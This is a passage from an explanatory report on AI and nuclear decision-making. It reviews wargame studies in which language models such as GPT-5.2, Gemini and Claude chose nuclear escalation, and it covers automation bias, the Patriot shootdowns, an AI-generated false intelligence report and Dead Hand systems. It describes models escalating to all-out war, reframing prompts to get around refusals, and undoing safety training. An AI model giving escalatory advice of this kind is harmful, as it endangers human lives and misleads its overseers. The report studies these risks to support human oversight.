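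The bottom eight options on the ladder were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture of restraint to complete surrender. No model chose any of them in about 650 decisions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times. Models de-escalated only by reducing their violence.

The rules help to explain this. The side that chose the more escalatory action usually gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that conceded would therefore normally have lost territory. Threats against enemy cities also counted fully only after a side had used a nuclear weapon. Human players might have conceded little under these rules too, but Payne did not run the game with people.

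Nuclear threats seldom worked in Payne's games, where the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time after a nuclear-level action. This makes the many threats in Jensen's results more worrying, since a threat may look like a moderate choice among five options and still worsen the crisis. However, the opponents in Payne's games were other language models, and a human government might respond differently.

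### Deadlines and misplaced confidence

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline beyond a limit of 40 turns, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. In the games with deadlines, the side with more territory at the deadline won unless one side had already won by building a large enough lead, which happened well before the deadline in half of these games. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It lost all four games that it played against other models without a deadline, but won six out of eight with one.

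The games with deadlines also had more alarming stories, and Payne acknowledges that the effects of the two cannot be fully separated. In one of these stories, the models read that the opponent was preparing a nuclear strike and that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". But Payne notes that GPT-5.2 held back without an enforced deadline, even after reading that survival required striking first, which is some evidence that the deadline itself mattered.

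The other models failed to predict the change. In one game, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it carried out. On the 19th turn, Gemini predicted an all-out conventional attack, partly because of that record, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign. In another game, Claude had a commanding lead with one turn left and took GPT-5.2's unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. These are small examples of the danger Scharre described, in which a system predicts well under ordinary conditions and fails when a crisis changes them.

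The first-strike story also tested how models respond to a false warning. It cited high-confidence intelligence that the enemy was in the final stages of preparing an attack, and both sides apparently received the same text. Gemini accepted the warning and chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn. In a different game, Claude noted that its briefing rated the intelligence as only moderately reliable "with significant gaps". It wrote that acting on a mistaken report could start the war it wanted to prevent, and its first move was to return its forces to their starting positions.

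### When an accident meets an extreme choice

Gemini's attack was the only one of the three all-out wars that a model chose. The other two came from a rule that simulated accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at the level of nuclear signalling or above, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three rungs higher. These replacements represented miscommunication, unauthorised action or technical failure. The game showed the opponent the resulting action without revealing that it was an accident.

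In one game GPT-5.2 chose a final warning before a strategic strike, and an accident moved that choice up one rung, to all-out war. In the other it chose several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident moved that choice up three rungs, to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

In both games a malfunction combined with a design failure. GPT-5.2 worked as its developers had built it and still recommended something close to the top of the ladder, because the scenario made losing look unacceptable. The simulated malfunction then moved that choice to the top. The same accident would have been far less serious after a milder choice. For example, an accident that raises the choice by three rungs turns a nuclear alert into a nuclear threat. An accident could produce all-out war only if a model had already chosen a large tactical campaign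 or something higher. Each choice of the final warning carried a 5 to 15 per cent chance of all-out war.

Studying only the accidents or only GPT-5.2's choices would lead people to underestimate the risk. An engineer with just the accidents to go on would look for the part that failed, while a researcher who saw just the choices would conclude that the model had always stopped short of destroying cities.

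### Reasoning in Japanese

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that the language a model reasons in can change its decision. In the experiment, two invented countries compete for a resource, and only the one the model advises has nuclear weapons. The first nine rounds are scripted, and the model makes its only choice in the tenth. Launching always wins the game, and the opponent cannot retaliate. Touchent presented the scenario as a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike.

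Nine models played the simulated crises in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, with 30 runs for each combination of language and situation. When its side was already winning and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93 per cent of the English runs and 17 per cent of the Japanese ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in Japanese, but only when it was winning. Five models, including GPT-5.2, launched in at least two-thirds of the runs in every language and situation.

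Touchent then tried to separate the effect of the prompt's language from the effect of the reasoning's language, using the situation in which Sonnet was already winning. When given an English prompt and instructed to do all its analysis in English, Sonnet launched 93 per cent of the time. When given the same English prompt but instructed to analyse in Japanese, it launched 37 per cent of the time. When both the prompt and the reasoning were in Japanese, it launched 7 per cent of the time.

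Sonnet launched in 40 per cent of runs before Touchent added any instruction about language. Telling it to write out its analysis in English raised the rate to 93 per cent, while having it reason in Japanese brought the rate back down to 37 per cent. The increase may be the more troubling result, because asking a model to write out its analysis sounds like a precaution.

Moral language in Sonnet's written reasoning may help explain the difference. The prompt did not mention morality or civilians, but Sonnet raised such concerns more often in Japanese and French than in English. Even in English, it launched in one of the 13 runs in which it used moral language and 11 of the 17 in which it did not. Touchent suggests that Japanese text may carry associations from the atomic bombings, although the models' reasoning almost never mentioned Hiroshima. Claude translated the prompts, so small differences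 in wording could also account for part of the effect.

The experiment suggests that a model's test results in one language may not hold in another. A developer could test a model in English and conclude that it was reckless, while an ally using it in another language, such as Japanese, found it cautious.

### How much prompts and settings can help

Elbaum and Panter argue that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature because users can control escalation with simple changes. They reran the peaceful version of Rivera's wargame using Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and scored each country's actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack.

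Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cut the average escalation score by 38 per cent, and lowering it to almost zero cut it by 48 per cent. Three additions to the prompt also lowered the score. A short summary of research on how conflicts escalate reduced it by only 8 per cent. An instruction to write down a strategy that balanced the country's goals against the risk of provoking others reduced it by 28 per cent. An instruction to write down ways of de-escalating reduced it by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks, which had already been rare, at about six across ten games.

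Anybody could make these changes, and their large effects show that a model's high escalation rate is not fixed. But the countries still escalated to some extent under every change. The evidence comes from one small model and ten games for each change, so larger models may respond differently.

The score also improves whenever escalation falls, even if the advice is bad. A program that always recommended surrender would score very well, and Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries achieved their other goals. Lowering a model's temperature has a similar limitation, because it makes the model give its most probable answer more often, which helps only if that answer is good.

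Prompts can make a model's advice more or less escalatory. An instruction to think about de-escalation lowered the scores in this experiment, but in Jensen's, adding two sentences about national survival and a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear recommendations for three of the eight models. An officer who leaves out the cautious instruction, or who asks for options that will force the enemy to back down, could get more escalatory advice without realizing that the wording of the prompt had changed it.

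### Why models recommend escalation

GPT-5.2 was the only model in all three 2026 experiments, and its results are hard to reconcile with a fixed tendency to recommend or avoid nuclear use. In Jensen's experiment, it recommended nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 of its escalation answers. In Payne's games, it rarely crossed the tactical nuclear threshold when there was no deadline, but always did when there was one. In Touchent's game, it launched at least 93 per cent of the time.

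The rules of each test explain much of this. Touchent's prompt stated that the country's leaders expected to win, and it offered guaranteed victory with no stated downside. Payne's game rewarded escalation with territory. Jensen's scenarios had no score and no definition of victory. A model that pursues the goal in its instructions will look reckless when told to win a game and cautious when given no goal. This is a design failure, like a badly chosen penalty in a prediction program. The same failure would occur in real use if a planner asked for the option most likely to prevail without including the president's other concerns.

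Models also differed under identical rules. When the two sides in Touchent's English game were level, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched and GPT-5.2 always did. In Payne's study, two copies of GPT-5.2 played a 40-turn game without going beyond nuclear signalling.

Training after the initial learning from text probably accounts for some of these differences. The best evidence is Rivera's comparison of the two versions of GPT-4, in which the version without that training launched nuclear attacks and the finished one did not. The unfinished model was also generally unreliable at following instructions, which may explain part of the gap. Payne suspects that similar training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but that a deadline could overcome this reluctance. The games' results are consistent with this, but outsiders do not know enough about how OpenAI trained the model to confirm it. Rivera and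 colleagues add that users can fairly easily undo safety training by training a model further, or get around it with prompts designed to do so.

The text that models first learn from may also be skewed toward escalation, because scholars of international relations write more about how wars escalate than about how governments calm them down. Rivera and colleagues proposed this hypothesis but did not test it, so it is reasonable but unproven. A proper test would train otherwise identical models on different mixtures of text and then put them through the same crises.

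The models may also have been role-playing. Payne's instructions described one leader as unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk. While playing that leader, Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait". Payne treats such remarks as signs of a strategy resembling President Nixon's "madman theory", the idea that an enemy will give way to a leader who seems irrational, but Gemini may have been playing the part it was given. Payne's best reply is that every model played both leaders and kept much of its own style. Role-play probably influenced what the models wrote about themselves more than it caused the differences between them.

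These explanations can all be partly true. The game-rules explanation seems the best supported, because the same model's behaviour changed so much from one experiment to another. The effect of rules is also the easiest to overlook in practice, since a real planner's instructions would look like an ordinary request for advice rather than the rules of a game.

### The missing human comparison

None of the three 2026 experiments included human players, so their results allow comparisons between models but not with the officials the models might advise. Lamparth's study did compare models with human players, though without nuclear options. Rivera and colleagues note that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious than the models they tested. Jensen and colleagues want to collect expert answers to their scenarios but expect experts to disagree sharply, so a useful comparison would need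 a wide range of experts.

No government has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, whereas Payne's models used them in almost every game. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. But history is an imperfect comparison because, as Payne notes, the record contains only crises that ended without nuclear use, and human restraint might fail under enough pressure. The models also did not risk death, and several of their scenarios included a statement that holding back would mean destruction.

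The results also apply to particular versions of these models. The newest ones tested are from the generation of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and all three developers have since released newer models. Past changes between versions went in both directions, so they do not show whether the newer models will be more or less aggressive. In Rivera's wargame, GPT-4 was much less violent than GPT-3.5. In Touchent's game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched more often in English than the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in all three situations.

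## Why a human in the loop may not catch the error

A language model that recommends a nuclear strike cannot order one, because a person would have to approve the strike first. This arrangement, known as a human in the loop, protects against a machine's mistake only if the person can notice the mistake and is willing to act on their doubt. In a nuclear crisis, they may have only a few minutes to do both.

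### How many minutes are left

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) lists the steps between the launch of Russian land-based missiles and an American launch under attack. The table shows the latest time a president could give the order, calculated from these steps.

| Step | Land-based missiles (minutes after launch) | Submarine missiles (minutes after launch) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the launch | 1 | 1 |
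| Warning crews report how confident they are | 4 | 4 |
| Officers reach the president | 9 | 5 |
| Briefing on the threat and the options ends | 10 | 6 |
| Last order that lets every silo missile leave in time | 17 | 5 |
| Last order that lets any silo missile leave in time | 22 | 10 |
| Warheads begin to land | 27 | 15 |

The land-based figures follow Blair's timetable and use 27 minutes for the first warheads, the early end of its range of 27 to 30 minutes. The submarine figures are a rough calculation from the same steps. They assume a 15-minute flight, the longest that *Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020) gives for a submarine attack, and that officers reach the president in one minute instead of five.

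In the land-based case, the president has seven minutes between the end of the briefing and the order. Ground radars, the second kind of sensor, confirm the attack between minutes 10 and 15, so a president who waited for them might have only two minutes left.

Other estimates of the president's time to decide range from two or three minutes at best (Lewis, *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*) to ten at most (Blair in The Japan Times, 2017). Much larger figures usually cover more than the decision. The 18 to 28 minutes given by NTI, a nuclear-security organisation, excludes only the time it takes to launch American missiles, so it also has to cover detection, assessment and briefing.

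A submarine attack would leave the president almost no time to decide. To launch all the silo missiles before they were hit, the president would have to give the order before the briefing ended. Launching even the first few would leave four minutes for the decision if the incoming missiles took 15 minutes to arrive, and none if they took ten. Blair concludes that such an attack could rule out launching on warning altogether.

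The warning crews have even less time than the president, about three minutes from detection to their first report. Blair writes that in the two most frightening false alarms, the crews took eight minutes to cancel the warning, and their superiors immediately dismissed them for being slow. In a real attack, an assessment five minutes late would cut the president's seven minutes to two. But those crews reached the right answer, and punishing them would have taught their successors to resolve their doubts faster.

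People also do not always use the available time well. In December 2024 the American cruiser Gettysburg shot down one of the US Navy's own jets. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, and that the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire until almost five minutes after the first report. Whatever part automation played, the delay took up most of the time a president would have to respond to a warning of nuclear attack.

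A president does not have to meet these deadlines. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) point out that a president can take as long as he or she likes and can always decide not to launch. They add that several administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch under attack, and that most American warheads at sea would survive a first strike. In their view, pressure to launch within minutes would be high only if Russia appeared to be attacking the whole American nuclear force with a good chance of success.

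That describes the policy fairly, but a false alarm can look like this kind of attack, as NORAD's did in November 1979. The procedures may also put more pressure on the president to launch than the policy does. Blair quotes General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, as saying that planners had built a system that "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch". Butler was describing the Cold War, but Blair wrote in 2020 that people who play the president in exercises still complained of being rushed into a decision on inadequate information.

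AI could speed up the steps before the president's decision. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* that two researchers at a Chinese military academy expect the United States to be able to cut its decision process from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. This is a rival's estimate, not an American plan. Supporters of AI argue that leaders would use the time saved to think, but RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, cautions that faster warning may instead leave less time for interpretation and consultation. A 90-second process would leave out most of the steps in which anyone could question the warning.

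### Trusting an adviser that has always been right

More time to check a warning would not help a person who saw no reason to doubt it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) warns that this bias could lead people in a crisis to defer to a warning system instead of using their own judgement.

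A survey experiment for an undergraduate thesis put 113 people in a position like Petrov's. Each participant went through five invented crises between the United States and North Korea. In each one, they saw 25 early-warning indicators and had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Some participants also saw a risk assessment that they thought came from a language model trained on military data, but the researcher had written or altered it.

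After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the adviser put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 per cent and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Of the participants whose adviser had been reliable in all four earlier crises, 31.4 per cent launched a strike, compared with 8.8 per cent of those with no adviser and 9.1 per cent of those who had seen the adviser make one obvious mistake earlier.

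The participants who followed the adviser had reason to trust it, since it had been right all four times. But four correct answers, like NORAD's four serious false alarms, are consistent with a failure rate as high as 53 per cent. Nearly a third of participants launched even though they could see that the indicators did not support the advice.

The experiment's percentages correspond to only about 11 launches in one group and three or four in each of the others, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. About two-thirds of the participants reported no significant relevant expertise. No group received the same bad advice from a human expert. People might have followed a trusted general just as readily, in which case the problem would be deference to advisers, whether human or AI. Real officers would take a nuclear decision more seriously than a survey, but they would also be under far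 more stress and might have years of good experience with their software instead of four examples.

### Trusting too little

People sometimes trust an algorithm too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey called this algorithm aversion in a 2015 paper of that name. In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. They seemed to forgive a person's errors more easily than a program's.

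In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested whether people rely on AI advice too much or too little. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and let them change their answers after a suggestion from a human or an AI system. Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent.

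These results suggest that a short course on AI could make an officer more likely to accept a wrong answer, by replacing suspicion with unwarranted confidence. But this is an inference, because Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI and did not train anyone. Their participants were members of the public, and early-warning officers may behave differently.

In the thesis experiment, seeing the adviser fail once brought the launch rate back to where it was without an adviser. This may be good news, but it could equally be algorithm aversion that happened to be correct because the adviser was wrong in the final crisis. The published results do not show whether the same participants would have rejected a sound warning.

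### The Patriot shootings

The best-documented military case is from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when crews of the American Patriot air-defence system killed three allied airmen in two incidents. The Patriot's software classifies what its radar detects, and the crew can either approve each shot or let the system fire automatically.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British board of inquiry, the classification rules were too broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification signal was apparently not working. The battery was still waiting for some of its communications equipment, which limited its view of what else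 was in the sky.

The crew had about a minute to decide, and they approved the shot. The board found that the Army had trained such crews to react quickly and trust the system, and that their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. It also thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down an American Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the Patriot network had displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Officers ordered the launchers made ready, apparently without intending to fire yet, but the system was in automatic mode and launched. A human was formally supervising the system, but it did not need that person's approval to fire.

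The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in its 2005 review that allied aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. With thousands of friendly flights for each enemy missile, even a low error rate was likely to endanger an allied crew. Nuclear warning has the same base-rate problem, because real attacks are far rarer than the harmless events that could be mistaken for them.

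The Board judged that the Patriot had also hit at least eight of the nine missiles. Crews who questioned every classification for several minutes might have let some of them through. The lesson for nuclear command is that a crew with a minute to decide, no other source of information and training that rewards agreement will seldom overrule the software, not that automation should be avoided in general.

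### When nobody can inspect the reasoning

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* also warns that badly designed automation could make warning and command systems harder for their users to understand. *‘Artificial Escalation’*, an opinion piece in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that an operator under stress cannot be expected to defy an AI system, since even the designers of such systems do not understand how they work. People would then hand over control while believing they still had it.

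Not knowing how a program reached its conclusion is a bigger problem for assessments than for warnings. Petrov did not need to know why the satellite's software was wrong, because he could compare its conclusion with other evidence. An officer could check a neural network's warning the same way. But if a program reports a 48 per cent chance that a rival intends to attack, the officer cannot observe that intention directly, and can check the facts the program used but not easily tell whether it weighed them sensibly.

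Asking the program to explain its decision may not help an officer find the error. The thesis researcher also ran the survey on two language models, ten times in each condition. In the final crisis, GPT-3.5 never launched without an adviser but launched nine times out of ten with the reliable one. In five of those nine cases, it explained the launch by citing the warning indicators and did not mention the advice, though the same indicators had not led it to launch without an adviser. An officer reading that explanation would have looked for the mistake in the indicators rather than in the advice.

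GPT-4 went from no launches to four in ten under the same conditions. Both models are old and newer ones may do better, but the result is a reason to be cautious about using one AI system to check another, because the checker may simply adopt the other system's conclusion.

### Skills that fade

To overrule a machine, people need to be able to do some of its work themselves, and they lose that ability if they stop practising. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

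Nuclear warning teams have already lost skills for reasons unrelated to AI. Chambers and colleagues write that during the Cold War, teams across the American government followed the daily routine of Soviet nuclear forces, which gave them a sense of what was normal. This practice has since withered. An officer today may therefore have less background knowledge to challenge a program's warning that a rival is behaving strangely.

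Better software could make the problem worse by giving officers less practice at rejecting false alarms. The lowest-level missile conferences of the Cold War, as many as 255 a year, gave officers regular experience of dismissing harmless alarms. If a new classifier filtered out 99 per cent of such events, officers would hold fewer than three conferences a year. Each remaining alarm would deserve more trust, but if one were false, the officers would have little recent experience to help them reject it.

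### A short list and a single decision

By the time a president considers a response, other people and their software have decided what the options are. In Blair's timetable, the briefer has one minute to describe the threat, the options and their consequences, and to make a recommendation. Chambers and colleagues expect that a president with so little time would most likely use preplanned options. Horowitz and colleagues warn that automated systems could narrow the options further and make escalation harder to prevent.

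A planning tool might score 20 possible responses by how many American missiles each would save, then display the best three, all of which involve launching within minutes. Waiting for radar to confirm the attack would score badly and not appear on the screen, because it saves no missiles if the attack is real. A president who rejected the two largest strikes and picked the smallest would be making the decision and even showing restraint, but the scoring rule would already have removed the one option that is right in a false alarm. The president would see no sign of an error, since every figure on the screen could be accurate.

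The final decision also belongs to one person. The president may ask for advice, but the Congressional Research Service notes that military advisers must then transmit and carry out the order. According to Blair, senior officials join the emergency conference if they can be reached in time, and speak only if the president asks for their views. He also reports, on the word of a general who was present, that in one exercise President Carter angrily ordered a massive counterattack in response to a limited Soviet strike, though he had received no misleading information from a machine.

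Sole authority can also be a safeguard. Even if every officer on the conference believed a false warning, the president could refuse to order a launch, and nobody could launch without that order. Requiring a second official to agree would add protection against a president's bad judgement, but much less against a false warning if both had heard the same briefing.

The president must approve a launch, but not the steps short of one. Blair recalls that in October 1973 a group of officials put American forces on worldwide alert while President Nixon slept. The bomber crews of June 1980 also started their engines without a presidential order. A machine's error can therefore worsen a crisis before the error reaches the president.

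### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had written with AI. CNN revealed the incident in September, citing four people familiar with it (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

The analyst worked for Special Operations Command and had information about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that the analyst put this information into a chatbot, which combined public sources with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The analyst then used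 AI again to turn the conclusion into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

The second use may have done as much harm as the first. People tend to have some doubts about a chatbot's answer, but officers are used to relying on reports in the official format, and this one apparently didn't show how the analyst had reached the conclusion. The military began planning to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air.

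Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the report. They found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, so they called the operation off. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Keating notes that nobody has explained publicly how the officials discovered the mistake.

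The case does count in favour of human oversight, because people found the error before anyone boarded the ship. They could do so because the operation took time to prepare, there was evidence about the cargo from sources other than the chatbot, and calling off the aircraft did little harm.

The incident counts against human oversight because the analyst accepted the chatbot's conclusion, and the people who planned the operation acted on the report before anyone had checked its source. A routine procedure should have caught the error before the aircraft took off. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, adds that American military and intelligence organisations have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. Other false reports may have gone unnoticed, and those would not appear in the news.

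Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, although how hard the analyst tried to check the answer is unknown. It fits the later readers less well, because they apparently did not know that a machine was involved and trusted what looked like a colleague's work. Training them to be sceptical of AI would not have helped unless somebody had told them where the conclusion came from.

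The story warrants some caution because all the published accounts rest on CNN's anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. Boarding the ship would have been a serious provocation, but the claim that it would have led to war is one source's opinion. Officials also had time to prepare a boarding party and send up aircraft, whereas a president facing an attack by land-based missiles would have about seven minutes.

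### What a meaningful check requires

To catch a mistake, a human needs enough time, independent evidence, the ability to refuse, and practice in refusing. A promise that a human will make the decision does not ensure these conditions.

A reviewer has enough time if the review can finish before the action becomes irreversible and an unfinished review does not lead to the action by default. While officials looked into the report on the Chinese ship, the worst likely result of delay was that the ship sailed on. Under a plan to launch before warheads land, each minute spent checking a warning seems to bring the loss of the silo missiles closer. A president can remove that pressure by deciding in advance to ride out an attack, whereas better display screens would leave it in place.

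Independent evidence has to come from data the program did not process. In 1980 officers had a direct feed from the sensors, and the officials who checked the ship report could compare it with what was known about the ship's cargo. A summary of the program's reasoning is not independent evidence, and neither is the output of a second program that was given the first one's answer. Reviewers also need to know which parts of a briefing came from AI so that they know what to check.

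People need more than formal authority to be able to refuse. The system must stop when a person says no or doesn't respond, which the Patriot in automatic mode did not do. The organisation must also tolerate people who refuse wrongly or take too long to reach the right decision. Launch crews are badly placed to provide this check because they see only the order. Blair writes that he and his fellow officers signed documents declaring their unreserved willingness to fire. The check therefore has to come from the president and the officers who assess the warning.

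Training most often neglects practice at recognising false warnings. Blair estimates that a typical missile officer performs hundreds of mock launches, and the Patriot crews had practised recognising threats more than false alarms. The thesis experiment suggests that seeing an adviser fail even once can make people look at the evidence again. Exercises could therefore include convincing false warnings, mixed with realistic simulated attacks so that staff do not learn to reject every warning.

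Exercises with planted errors would also show how well the human check works. A team would have to catch 59 planted errors in a row before its commander could conclude, by the usual statistical standard, that it catches at least 95 per cent of them. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of error the planners had thought of.

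## Automated retaliation and the arguments over it

A surprise strike that killed a country's leaders might leave its missiles intact but nobody to order their launch. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, usually called the Dead Hand by Western writers, so that a launch order could still go out after the leadership was dead. In 2019 two American analysts proposed an AI system for the United States that would go further. Recent experiments suggest a government might also want such a system to make its nuclear threats more believable.

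### How Perimeter works

Most public knowledge of Perimeter comes from interviews. For *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) spoke with Russians who had designed and operated it, and American officials confirmed key details. For *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, Thompson (2009) spoke at length with Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) summarises how the sensors lead to a launch. Together these accounts describe five steps.

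1. In a crisis, the General Staff, the highest Soviet military body, switches the system on by sending a message to a radio station near Moscow. The message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles, which the General Staff otherwise keeps from lower commands. Until then, Thompson writes, the system lies "semi-dormant".
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
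3. If they find one, the system checks whether it still has a communications link to the leadership. If the link is dead, it assumes that the leaders are too.
4. Authority to launch passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker.
5. The station radios the order to special rockets as far as 600 miles away. These launch automatically and fly for about 30 minutes over the missile fields, broadcasting the order as they go. The nuclear missiles then fire without any action by their own crews.

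The Soviet Union rehearsed the last step on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two missiles fired 40 minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test. According to Blair, the first was a communications rocket that relayed the launch order, and the second was a long-range missile in Kazakhstan that launched on receiving it. The exercise is good evidence that an order could travel this way, but much weaker evidence about whether the sensors could recognise a nuclear attack.

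The accounts differ most over the people in the fourth step. Blair describes a small team that carries out "certain mechanical procedures" while everything else runs automatically. Schwartz and Horowitz write that an official in the bunker receives the authority to launch, which implies a choice. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, puts three officers there. If the team only turns keys when a light comes on, Perimeter is close to fully automatic, but if the officers may refuse, Perimeter passes the launch decision to them.

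Its present condition is even less certain. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019), citing the Russian defence ministry's website, says it entered service in 1986. In 2009 Thompson told ABC News, in *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, that it was "on lower alert". In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, confirmed in a newspaper interview that it existed and was on combat duty. A later Interfax report, reproduced in Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*, says that Russia has modernised it, based on an interview with Viktor Yesin, who ran the missile forces' main staff in the 1990s.

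Ryabikhin also mentions an unconfirmed claim that AI software is at the centre of the system. In the Soviet version, this software probably followed rules written by programmers, since Schwartz and Horowitz class Perimeter as a hard-coded system. Any later changes Russia has made to it are unknown.

### How it could make an early launch less likely

The best argument for Perimeter is that it leaves an attacker little to gain from killing the leaders who could order retaliation. Suppose a surprise attack has a 60 per cent chance of killing them all. Without a backup system, the attacker has a 60 per cent chance of escaping retaliation, which might be tempting in a desperate crisis. If a backup system would still retaliate nine times out of ten, that chance falls to 6 per cent.

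The other half of the argument is that the system makes its owner less likely to launch on a false warning. A leader who receives a doubtful warning and expects to be dead in ten minutes has a strong reason to launch at once. With Perimeter, the leader could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would still follow if the warning was true, and switch it off again if nothing exploded. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a passage in which Thompson's sources said that this was the system's purpose, and one of them said it was there "to cool down all these hotheads".

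A backup system could have a large effect on the decision to launch. In the earlier case, a mistaken launch does nine times as much harm as a missed attack, so a leader should launch only if more than 90 per cent certain that the attack is real. If a backup system cut the harm of a missed attack to a tenth, the threshold would rise to about 99 per cent, and 95 per cent certainty would no longer justify a launch.

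This is a serious argument, and it fits Podvig's account of Soviet plans, in which the leaders would wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating. But Perimeter protects the ability to order a launch, not the missiles themselves, so a leader who feared losing most of the silo missiles would still feel pressed to launch them early. Also, the claim that Perimeter calmed anyone comes from people involved with the system, and there is no public record of a Soviet leader choosing to wait because of it.

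Secrecy weakens the first half of the argument much more than the second. A rival cannot fear a system it has never heard of, a problem satirized in the film *Dr. Strangelove*. When Thompson told James Woolsey, a former CIA director, about Perimeter, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." His reply suggests that Perimeter had not deterred him, although American officials were also reluctant to discuss it. But Soviet leaders knew about their own system, so it could have restrained them even if nobody in Washington had heard of it.

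The United States relied on people to deal with the same problem. Blair wrote in 1993 that American commanders had held authority to retaliate if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These arrangements lasted from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, and Blair presumed they were still in force. The conditions are much like Perimeter's, but when both are met, a commander can still decide that something is wrong.

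### The proposal for an American system

In August 2019 two American deterrence specialists argued in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that the United States might need to automate its response (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019). They said new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order. They were referring to stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons, which can manoeuvre and fly at more than five times the speed of sound. They thought a president might have six minutes at most to decide.

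They considered three other options. The United States could make its forces more likely to survive a first strike, for example by putting land-based missiles on roads and railways, but it would have to accept many American deaths before it responded. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming, an option they called antithetical to American values. Or it could put its own fast-arriving weapons near its rivals, hoping to frighten them into arms control.

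Under the fourth option, the president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. AI would then detect an attack, pick the matching response and direct the forces. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged that AI's failures are "numerous" and that a program cannot learn nuclear war through repeated play, the way one learned the board game Go. They said their main concern was the shrinking time to respond, not whether the United States chose this particular remedy.

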